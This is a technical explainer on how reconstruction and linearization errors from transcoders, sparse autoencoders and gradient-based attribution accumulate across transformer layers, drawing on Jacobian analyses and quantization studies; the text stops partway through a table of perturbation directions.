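# How approximation errors build up when tracing a transformer's computation across many layers

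## What is being approximated, and where the errors enter

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these outputs by the steps inside the network that produce them. They call the explanation of one behavior a circuit, and the work of finding it circuit tracing.

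Tracing a large model exactly is impractical. Some of its layers are too complex to follow directly, so researchers replace them with simpler approximations. Testing every internal part by experiment would take too many runs, so they estimate most effects from derivatives. Both methods introduce slight errors at each step, and any error in the output of layer 3 becomes part of the input to layer 4.

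### The residual stream

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer then applies an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), and both work by addition. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

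$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $l$ numbers the layer, $t$ the token position and $h$ the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every block so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities.

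Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much the token draws on itself and on each earlier token. The head then adds a weighted sum of those tokens' vectors, after a linear transformation, to the token's vector in the stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a larger set of hidden values, called neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream.

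Before a block reads the stream, the model also normalizes the vector, rescaling it by a measure of its overall size. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of this operation folds into the neighboring weight matrices. The remaining scale factor depends on the whole vector, so a change along one direction slightly alters how strongly the block receives every other direction.

Suppose someone adds a small vector to the stream at layer 5. The vector stays in the sum because later blocks only add to it. Each later block also receives a slightly different input, so it adds a slightly different output, and attention heads carry the difference to later tokens. A later block can remove the original vector only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which would clear information out of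 the stream. A disturbance at one layer therefore reaches all later layers, but the architecture alone doesn't determine whether it arrives larger or smaller.

### Why researchers replace the MLPs

An attention head is easy to trace through when its attention pattern is held fixed, because it is then a linear map. MLPs are harder to trace because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

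Dictionaries are an attempt to undo the smearing. A dictionary is a learned set of directions, called features, of which only a few are active on any one token. The best-known type, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs an activation from that same activation. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models under the name *Gemma Scope*, define it by

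$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how active each feature is, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the feature directions in those proportions. The activation function $\sigma$ is JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. Training minimizes $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, the squared error plus a penalty for each active feature. A dictionary is never exact because the penalty favors using fewer features even when this adds some error.

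An SAE describes a state of the network and leaves the MLP itself in place. To learn how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, one still has to pass through thousands of neurons, and the answer holds only for the input at hand. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

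$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

With transcoders in place, the direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it describes the model only as far as the transcoder matches the MLP, and that the derivation gives no bound on the error that the approximation introduces into the contributions.

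A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. If a concept persists through ten layers, ten transcoders may each learn it again. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoids this by letting a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^\ell$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$,

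$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The training loss again has a reconstruction part and a sparsity part, each summed over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

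Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researcher sets. The tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features.

Because of the sum in $\hat{y}^\ell$, a wrong activation at layer 1 of a CLT enters the layer-9 reconstruction directly, through the decoder from layer 1 to layer 9, as well as through the residual stream. In a chain of per-layer transcoders, it would reach layer 9 only through the residual stream.

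As of late 2026, researchers disagree about whether dictionaries are needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tracing through neurons would still introduce approximation error, because a readable trace keeps the strong activations and drops the weak ones.

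### Activation patching and the gradient shortcut

Activation patching is the standard experiment for finding which parts of a network caused an output. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, then runs it on the first prompt again with one internal activation replaced by its value from the second run. All later layers recompute, and the experimenter measures the change in a single output number, such as the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. If $M$ is that number as a function of the activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the change in activation, the effect is $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$.

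Intervening on each component separately takes a lot of computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that $N$ candidate components require $N$ separate interventions for every prompt. A dictionary can have millions of features.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each internal activation by multiplying the change in that activation by a gradient, which is the slope of the output measure with respect to the activation. One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes all these slopes together. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes. But a slope describes the effect of a very small change, and a patch is not small. The estimate assumes that the output measure keeps changing at the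 same rate across the whole patch.

The gradient can mispredict a patch's effect even for a single neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. At an input of −1, the neuron's slope is zero, so the gradient predicts that no patch will change the output. But a patch that raises the input by 3 changes the output from 0 to 2.

### Two errors that need not move together

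Reconstruction error is the difference between a true activation or layer output and the dictionary's version of it. Linearization error is the difference between the true effect of an intervention and the effect that a gradient predicts. Linearization error occurs even when no dictionary is used. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured it in *When Attribution Patching Lies* by patching the original components of ordinary language models, and traced most of it to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component.

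Many traces take gradients through dictionaries, and there the two problems mix. Write $\hat{M}$ for the output measure computed with dictionaries in place of MLPs. The gap between the true effect and the estimate $\nabla\hat{M}(a)\cdot\delta$ splits into two parts:

$$\Big[M(a+\delta)-M(a)-\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta\Big] + \Big[\nabla M(a)-\nabla\hat{M}(a)\Big]\cdot\delta$$

The first bracket is linearization error in the original model. The second is the dictionaries' error in slope. Neither contains $M(a)-\hat{M}(a)$, the error in value, even though the reconstruction term in the training losses above penalizes this error.

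An approximation can be close to a function in value and still have the wrong slope. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to any smooth function changes its value by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by as much as 10. Adding a constant of 5 instead shifts every value by 5 and leaves the slope unchanged.

Real transcoders show something of the first pattern. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobian of a transcoder with that of the MLP it replaces. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small input changes alter the output. In Gemma 3 4B the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copied individual neurons, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Across the late layers, keeping only each layer's strongest neurons, with no learned correction,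 matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, although transcoders reconstruct the output better. This is a first-order comparison, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the mismatch persists under full-sized interventions. It is still a strong reason not to treat a good reconstruction score as evidence of good gradients.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that reproduces the original model's output exactly on one prompt, because they add back whatever the dictionaries missed. This exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models will respond the same way when someone changes an activation. They call the degree to which the responses match "mechanistic faithfulness".

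### The measures

The basic score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), also called normalized squared error:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always answering with the average. Values above 1 do occur; Shabalin and Piotrowski got them from pruned neurons before any correction. Explained variance, or $R^2$, is one minus the FVU.

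Some "normalized errors" use a different denominator. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also reports the average length of the error divided by the average length of the activation, without subtracting the mean. All of its replacement layers score below 0.3 on this ratio, while their explained variance is only guaranteed to be above 0.6. If activations share a large constant part, reconstructing that part counts as success under this ratio but not under the FVU.

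Cosine similarity, $x\cdot\hat{x}/(\lVert x\rVert\lVert\hat{x}\rVert)$, compares directions and ignores length. It can make a reconstruction look more accurate than it is, because a cosine of $c$ leaves at least $1-c^2$ of the squared length unaccounted for. A cosine of 0.92 therefore means a shortfall of at least 15%. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) provides a check on real data, reporting an $R^2$ of about 0.86 in the middle layers of an image model, where the cosine dips to about 0.92.

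The other measures look at the output after the dictionary has taken the place of the true activation. KL divergence compares the two next-token distributions,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{repl}}) = \sum_i p_{\text{orig}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(i)}{p_{\text{repl}}(i)}$$

and is zero only if they are identical. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next in a text, and its rise after the swap shows how much prediction has suffered. The size of a rise is easy to misjudge. Bushnaq (2024), in a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is a far greater loss of ability than going from 4.5 to 5.0. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a residual stream typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

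Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which the replacement and the original rank the same token first. It depends heavily on the prompts. To exclude easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their best CLT for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on 50% of these. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small model on its own set of task prompts. The models, dictionaries and prompts all differ, so these numbers don't show which dictionary is better.

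A replacement's reconstruction error can be a poor guide to how much it changes the model's output. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and on the output of single blocks, yet the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more. They suspect this is because one block's output is usually a small part of the stream, so a large error in it is still a small error in the sum. Squared error also rewards a dictionary for capturing whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features on a cluster around one high-variance direction, though scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct the output of pruned neurons, the neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence even though their FVU remained much worse.

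The reconstruction scores were designed to describe individual layers, not a whole network. Researchers usually compute them with the true activations as input, but when every MLP is replaced, each dictionary after the first receives a residual stream that earlier dictionaries have already altered. The CLT that agreed with its model on only 50% of tokens had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, also warns that a small error in each block can build up into a substantial drift in the image. If each layer is off by 10%, the final output could be off by 10%, several times that, or hardly at all, depending on what later layers do to the errors.

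## Calculating how an error at one layer reaches the last

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, we can relate the error at one layer to the error at the end of the network with a short calculation.

### The error recursion

Write $x_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, with all token positions stacked into one long vector. Write $f_\ell$ for everything that the layer adds, attention and MLP together. The original model computes $x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(x_{\ell-1})$. An approximate model uses $\hat{f}_\ell$ instead and ends up with a different stream, $\hat{x}_\ell = \hat{x}_{\ell-1} + \hat{f}_\ell(\hat{x}_{\ell-1})$. Let $e_\ell = \hat{x}_\ell - x_\ell$ be the error. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting $f_\ell(\hat{x}_{\ell-1})$, gives

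$$e_\ell = e_{\ell-1} + \Big[f_\ell(\hat{x}_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(x_{\ell-1})\Big] + \Big[\hat{f}_\ell(\hat{x}_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(\hat{x}_{\ell-1})\Big]$$

So far this is exact. The old error stays in the sum, the original layer responds to a wrong input (first bracket), and the approximation makes a new error $\varepsilon_\ell$ (second bracket). When the old error is small, the response is roughly $J_\ell e_{\ell-1}$, where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of $f_\ell$, so

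$$e_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\,e_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell$$

Starting from zero error and applying this $L$ times gives

$$e_L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})\,\varepsilon_\ell$$

Each new error is thus multiplied by one factor for every layer above it. With two layers to go, the product is $I + J_{L-1} + J_L + J_L J_{L-1}$. Its four terms give the error itself, layer $L-1$'s response to it, layer $L$'s response to it, and layer $L$'s response to layer $L-1$'s response. Each term is one route to the output, and an error made 20 layers from the end has $2^{20}$ routes, about a million.

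In this formula, the new error $\varepsilon_\ell$ is measured on the altered input. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such inputs are unlike those used to train the dictionaries, so $\varepsilon_\ell$ can be larger than expected from a reconstruction score. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, instead measures the new error on the true input, which requires using the Jacobian of the approximation $\hat{f}_\ell$. The choice matters for transcoders, whose Jacobians Shabalin and Piotrowski found to be a poor match for those of the MLPs.

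A cross-layer transcoder obeys the same recursion, but its new errors are related to one another, because each feature writes to several layers.

The first-order step drops a remainder that grows with the square of the error, at least while the layer is smooth. This remainder matters once the error is large enough to switch neurons on or off or to move attention from one token to another. The first-order estimate can also overstate the error's effect, as on activation plateaus, where a moderate disturbance barely changes the model's output. The recursion becomes exact again if $J_\ell$ is the average Jacobian along the straight line from $x_{\ell-1}$ to $\hat{x}_{\ell-1}$, but computing that average requires already having the altered stream.

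### An example with 32 layers

We can estimate the error numerically by replacing each matrix $I+J_\ell$ with a single gain $g$ that multiplies an error's length without changing its direction. We assume that the stream has length 1 at every layer and that each of 32 layers adds a new error of length 0.01.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, new errors that point in unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. With $g=1$, the total is $0.01\sqrt{32} \approx 0.06$. If the errors all point the same way, their lengths add, and the total is 0.32. For any other gain, aligned errors form a geometric series that sums to $0.01\,(g^{32}-1)/(g-1)$.

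| Effect of each layer on the inherited error | Total, unrelated directions | Total, all aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Carries it unchanged ($g = 1$) | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Amplifies it by 5% ($g = 1.05$) | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Damps it by 10% ($g = 0.9$) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The gain also determines which layers contribute most to the final error. With 5% amplification per layer, the first layer's error grows to 0.045 by the last layer, more than four times the last layer's own contribution. With 10% damping per layer, it shrinks to 0.0004, and the last ten layers account for two thirds of the aligned total.

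Doubling the depth to 64 layers leaves the damped total at 0.10, because damping already removes as much error as each new layer adds. The amplified total rises to 4.3, more than four times the length of the stream. No first-order calculation is reliable for an error that large, and it is already doubtful at 0.75, so these amplified totals show that the error becomes large but not how large.

Real errors fall between the table's columns. Errors would point in the same direction if, for example, the dictionaries at many layers all missed a concept that persists across them. A new error can also oppose the error already present, a case the table leaves out.

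### Relative error in a growing stream

The assumption of constant length is false for most models. Measurements from 2023 on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, found that the stream's norm (its length) grew by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. Newer models differ widely. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares the average norm at the last token after the first and final layers:

| Model | First layer | Final layer | Growth |
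|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3015.6 | 192× |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1452.6 | 139× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× |
| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× |

The error may grow unevenly across layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of only 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the range of layers it analyzed, so the growth probably depends heavily on which layers are chosen.

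*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers an explanation for why the norm grows. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after $L$ layers has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, as with independent errors. A later layer must then add a vector of about that length to have a comparable effect, which increases the norm further.

Relative error is the error's length divided by the stream's, $r_\ell = \lVert e_\ell\rVert/\lVert x_\ell\rVert$. It matters because blocks read a normalized stream. For LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the Jacobian, leaving out the learned scale factors, as

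$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\left(P - a\,uu^{\top}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries, $P$ subtracts the mean, $u$ is the direction of the stream after that subtraction, and $a$ is slightly below 1. A block receives any error divided by $\sigma(x)$. The second term removes almost all of the error along $u$, so an error that only makes the stream longer has almost no effect on later blocks.

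In Llama-3.1-8B, 136-fold growth in the length of the residual stream would be about 17% per layer if it were even. If each later layer amplifies an error from the first layer by 5%, the error is 4.5 times its original size by the last layer, but its size relative to the stream has fallen to about a thirtieth of what it was. This dilution only reduces the relative size of errors from earlier layers. A late layer that writes long vectors will add correspondingly large errors unless its approximation is more accurate.

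Dilution also depends on the architecture. The factor $I+J_\ell$ applies to pre-norm models, which normalize only each block's input. Post-norm models normalize the stream itself after each addition. *KiteNorm* (2026) shows that the normalization's Jacobian, $N_\ell$, then multiplies the skip path as well, so each factor becomes $N_\ell(I+J_\ell)$. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes recent designs, including Attention Residuals and Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections, that keep the stream's magnitude from growing. Such models have no stream growth to dilute an old error.

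### Why worst-case bounds are too loose

A guaranteed limit on the final error would be useful, and Xu proves one. Let $K_m$ be the largest factor by which layer $m$ can magnify a change in its input, before the old stream is added back. Then

$$\lVert e_L\rVert \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert\varepsilon_\ell\rVert\prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L}(1+K_m)$$

The bound is correct but usually too loose to be useful. If every $K_m$ is 1, the bound on the error in the 32-layer example is about 43 million, while the stream itself has length 1.

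The bound is far too high even when $K_m$ is small, because it ignores direction. Suppose each layer responds to an error by writing a tenth of it with the opposite sign, so $J_m = -0.1I$. This is the damped row of the table, where aligned errors total 0.10. The bound uses only the size of the response, $K_m = 0.1$, which amounts to 10% growth per layer and gives a total of 2.0, twenty times too high. No choice of $K_m$ can represent damping, because every factor in the bound is at least 1.

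A layer's spectral norm, the most it can stretch an error in any direction, is also a poor guide to how much a typical error grows. If a layer multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, its spectral norm is 10, but a randomly oriented error grows by only about 1.2%. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes both quantities for the blocks of a trained language model. The average can mislead too, because actual dictionary errors may not point in random directions.

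The constants are looser still if they must hold for every possible input. At an actual activation $x$, LayerNorm magnifies changes by at most $1/\sigma(x)$. Over all inputs, the bound is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the bound for a single LayerNorm is about 316.

### Products of Jacobians in trained models

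Multiplying the layers' actual Jacobian matrices keeps track of an error's direction as well as its size. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed these matrices for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. The directions that one layer stretches most overlapped with those the next layer stretches most about as much as chance would predict. This is another reason multiplying worst-case norms overstates how much an error grows.

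They then multiplied the Jacobians of all layers and calculated the product's effective rank, a count of the directions that matter. It is given by $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th squared singular value's share of the total (a singular value is the stretch along one of the matrix's principal directions). In Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was 6.7. In OLMo it was about 326 at random initialization and 42 after training, so training produces the funnel.

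A low effective rank means that errors in a few directions come out much larger than the rest. This can happen because those few are amplified as well as because the others are damped, so the other errors need not vanish. Fernando and Guitchounts found that effective rank collapses most steeply in early layers, where a few directions grow strongly. The growth factors are also absolute, so in a stream that grows 136-fold, an error has to grow 136-fold to stay the same size relative to the stream.

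Nor do eigenvalues settle whether errors grow. The matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 5\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalue above 0.9, which suggests damping of 10% per layer. Yet it sends the vector $(0,1)$ to $(5, 0.9)$, and after 32 applications the result is still 6 times as long as the original. Mathematicians call such matrices non-normal. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

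The Jacobians were computed by running each block on a single token by itself, so they leave out everything that attention carries between positions.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, do include later positions. They borrow the finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the study of chaotic systems. For a product of $T$ layer Jacobians with singular values $s_i$, it is

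$$\chi_i = \frac{1}{T}\log s_i$$

The exponent is positive when an error grows and negative when it shrinks. Growth of 5% per layer corresponds to an exponent of 0.049, and shrinkage of 10% per layer to −0.105. A network has one exponent for each direction, so the same model can amplify errors in some directions and shrink them in others.

The tool they study, the Jacobian lens, averages Jacobians over many contexts to find directions that affect what a model goes on to write. In the four open models they tested, these directions produced larger responses in the final layer on held-out text than random directions did. They also warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians in it. This warning applies to Fernando and Guitchounts's eigenvalues, which came from averages over samples.

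Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for arbitrarily little of the variance in the activations. A dictionary could therefore miss a strongly amplified direction and still have an FVU near zero.

### Evidence from quantized models

The same recursion applies to quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Every layer then adds a small new error. Researchers can directly observe how the errors accumulate by running both the original and the quantized model in full and subtracting one residual stream from the other.

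Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, did this for Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with 3-bit weights. They describe the squared relative error $R_\ell$ by

$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell$$

Feeding the altered stream through the original layer gave the gain $G_\ell$, and feeding the true stream through the quantized layer gave the new error $Q_\ell$. Iterating the formula with these measurements closely reproduced the observed error. Inherited error made up most of the total at every depth. The smaller models kept amplifying it through the middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or damped it slightly, apart from isolated peaks.

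Performance followed the same order. On standard benchmarks, after subtracting what guessing would score, the smallest model kept 31% of its performance and the largest kept 88%. With 2-bit weights, every model kept less than 9%, so larger models tolerate larger errors only within limits.

These gains are calculated from total squared lengths, which a few very large coordinates can dominate, so a relative error for the whole vector may not reflect the error in most of its coordinates. When Zhou and colleagues used such a total as a score, it correctly ranked models of different sizes by retained performance in only 47.7% of pairs, no better than chance. Scores based on the median coordinate were right in about 88% of pairs. The median-based curves also show less accumulated error in larger models, so the main finding doesn't depend on the total alone.

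Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, looked for the source of the damping. Let $d_\ell = e_\ell - e_{\ell-1}$ be everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the error, its response to the old error included. Then, exactly,

$$\lVert e_\ell\rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\ell-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert d_\ell\rVert^2 + 2\langle e_{\ell-1}, d_\ell\rangle$$

The last term is negative when a layer's contribution points against the error from earlier layers. In Qwen3-32B with 4-bit weights, this term canceled 50% of what the $\lVert d_\ell\rVert^2$ terms added over the first 48 of 64 layers. With random weights, whose rounding errors were about as large, it canceled almost nothing, and the final error was 5.5 times larger.

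Two interventions on blocks 17 to 48 tested whether the opposition between each layer's contribution and the inherited error matters. Turning the contributions perpendicular to that error, without changing their size, raised the final relative error 2.9-fold. Flipping the sign of the opposing contributions raised it 8.4-fold.

The layers' response to a wrong input accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation, and the rounding of their own weights for almost none. In the recursion, $J_\ell e_{\ell-1}$ tends to point against $e_{\ell-1}$. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding of little interaction between new and inherited error, because their gain $G_\ell$ already includes the response. The behavior resembles self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a deleted component.

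Errors tend to cancel, but not always. Chen and colleagues left about 0.28% of token positions out of their averages because the quantized stream's length differed too much from the original's. Cancellation can fail more broadly in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *LoopQuant* (2026) found that under conventional quantization the relative error in one such model passed 1.2, so the error was longer than the stream. A plausible reason is that repeating the same layers stretches the same directions on every pass, whereas successive layers in an ordinary stack mostly stretch different ones.

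The direction of an error also matters when the model turns the final stream into token scores. In Qwen3-32B, quantization rotated the normalized final vector by 12.5° on average. But the angle between that vector and a given token's output vector changed by only 0.16° on average, because a rotation in a random direction is almost entirely perpendicular to any one token's vector. Although the final relative error averaged about 0.25, benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.43 percentage points. An error of the same size that pointed from one candidate token's output vector toward another's would change their relative scores more.

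It is uncertain how much of this carries over to dictionaries. If a researcher replaces one MLP and leaves all later layers intact, those layers can still respond to the error as they normally would. In a full replacement model, transcoders supply the MLPs' part of the response, and the transcoders' Jacobians are often wrong. A stack of transcoders could therefore lose some of the cancellation even if each transcoder reconstructs its layer well.

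## Measuring whether a model amplifies or damps a disturbance

Later layers can cancel much of the error that quantization introduces. To test whether they also cancel another kind of error, such as a dictionary's reconstruction error, a researcher can add that error to the residual stream and measure how the later layers' outputs change. The test takes only two runs of the model, but the result depends heavily on which vector the researcher adds.

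### The procedure

Run the model on a prompt and save the residual stream after every layer. Choose a layer $\ell$, a unit vector $d$ and a size $\alpha$. Then run the model on the same prompt again, replacing $x_\ell$ with $x_\ell+\alpha d$ and letting all later layers recompute. At each later layer $m$, subtract the saved stream from the new one to get the difference $\Delta_m$. Two ratios describe how it has grown:

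$$A_m=\frac{\lVert\Delta_m\rVert}{\alpha},\qquad A_m^{\text{rel}}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_m\rVert/\lVert x_m\rVert}{\alpha/\lVert x_\ell\rVert}$$

Values above 1 mean amplification and values below 1 mean damping. The two ratios can disagree because the residual stream grows. At the output, the usual measure is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the disturbance.

Adding a vector also changes the stream's length, which normalization mostly removes. Many experimenters therefore rotate the activation by an angle $\theta$ and keep its length constant:

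$$x(\theta)=\cos\theta\;x+\sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat{d}_\perp$$

Here $\hat{d}_\perp$ is the unit vector along the part of $d$ perpendicular to $x$. A 10° rotation moves the activation by 17% of its length, and a 40° rotation moves it by 68%. A dictionary error 30% as long as the activation moves it about as far as a 17° rotation.

Measured this way, the growth of a disturbance varies with depth. In the model examined in *Chaos in reason*, a small perturbation grew rapidly over the first few layers, leveled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a steering vector, which is meant to push the output in a chosen direction, and reports that the stream recovers. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned toward 1, and the disturbance's component along the injected vector decayed exponentially.

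The length $\lVert\Delta_m\rVert$ shows whether the whole disturbance shrank. The other two measurements are not enough, because both can change while the length stays constant. The cosine rises when the stream grows, and the component along the original vector falls when layers turn the disturbance in another direction.

The size $\alpha$ must also be chosen carefully. In *Chaos in reason*, the response was proportional to the perturbation until the perturbation was small enough for 16-bit rounding to hide it. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that with extremely small steps, most changes to the input had no effect, while a few caused sudden jumps. Dividing such a jump by a tiny step gives a very large slope that comes from the rounding, not the model. It is safer to test a range of sizes and check that halving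 a small perturbation halves the response.

That check fails for KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change in the logits. Halving a small perturbation divides the KL by about four, so the curve starts out flat even if no layer damps anything. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed the stream after the last layer, where nothing could damp the change, and the KL curve still looked like a step. They therefore mainly used the distance between the final-layer activations.

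The layer where a disturbance is largest need not have the most effect on the result. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) corrupted math problems with typos and similar noise, then compared how far the streams diverged at each layer with how much activation patching at that layer changed the result. In the two models with the clearest patching results, the layers with the most divergence tended to have the least causal effect.

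### Why the direction decides the result

A trained model responds strongly to some directions of the residual stream and hardly at all to others. Most of these experiments use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Suppose that only 10 of those dimensions affected the output. A random unit vector is spread roughly evenly over all 768, so its component within those 10 would have a length of only about 0.11. An error of the same size that lay entirely within the 10 would have about nine times the effect.

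Researchers commonly use these directions:

| Direction | How to construct it |
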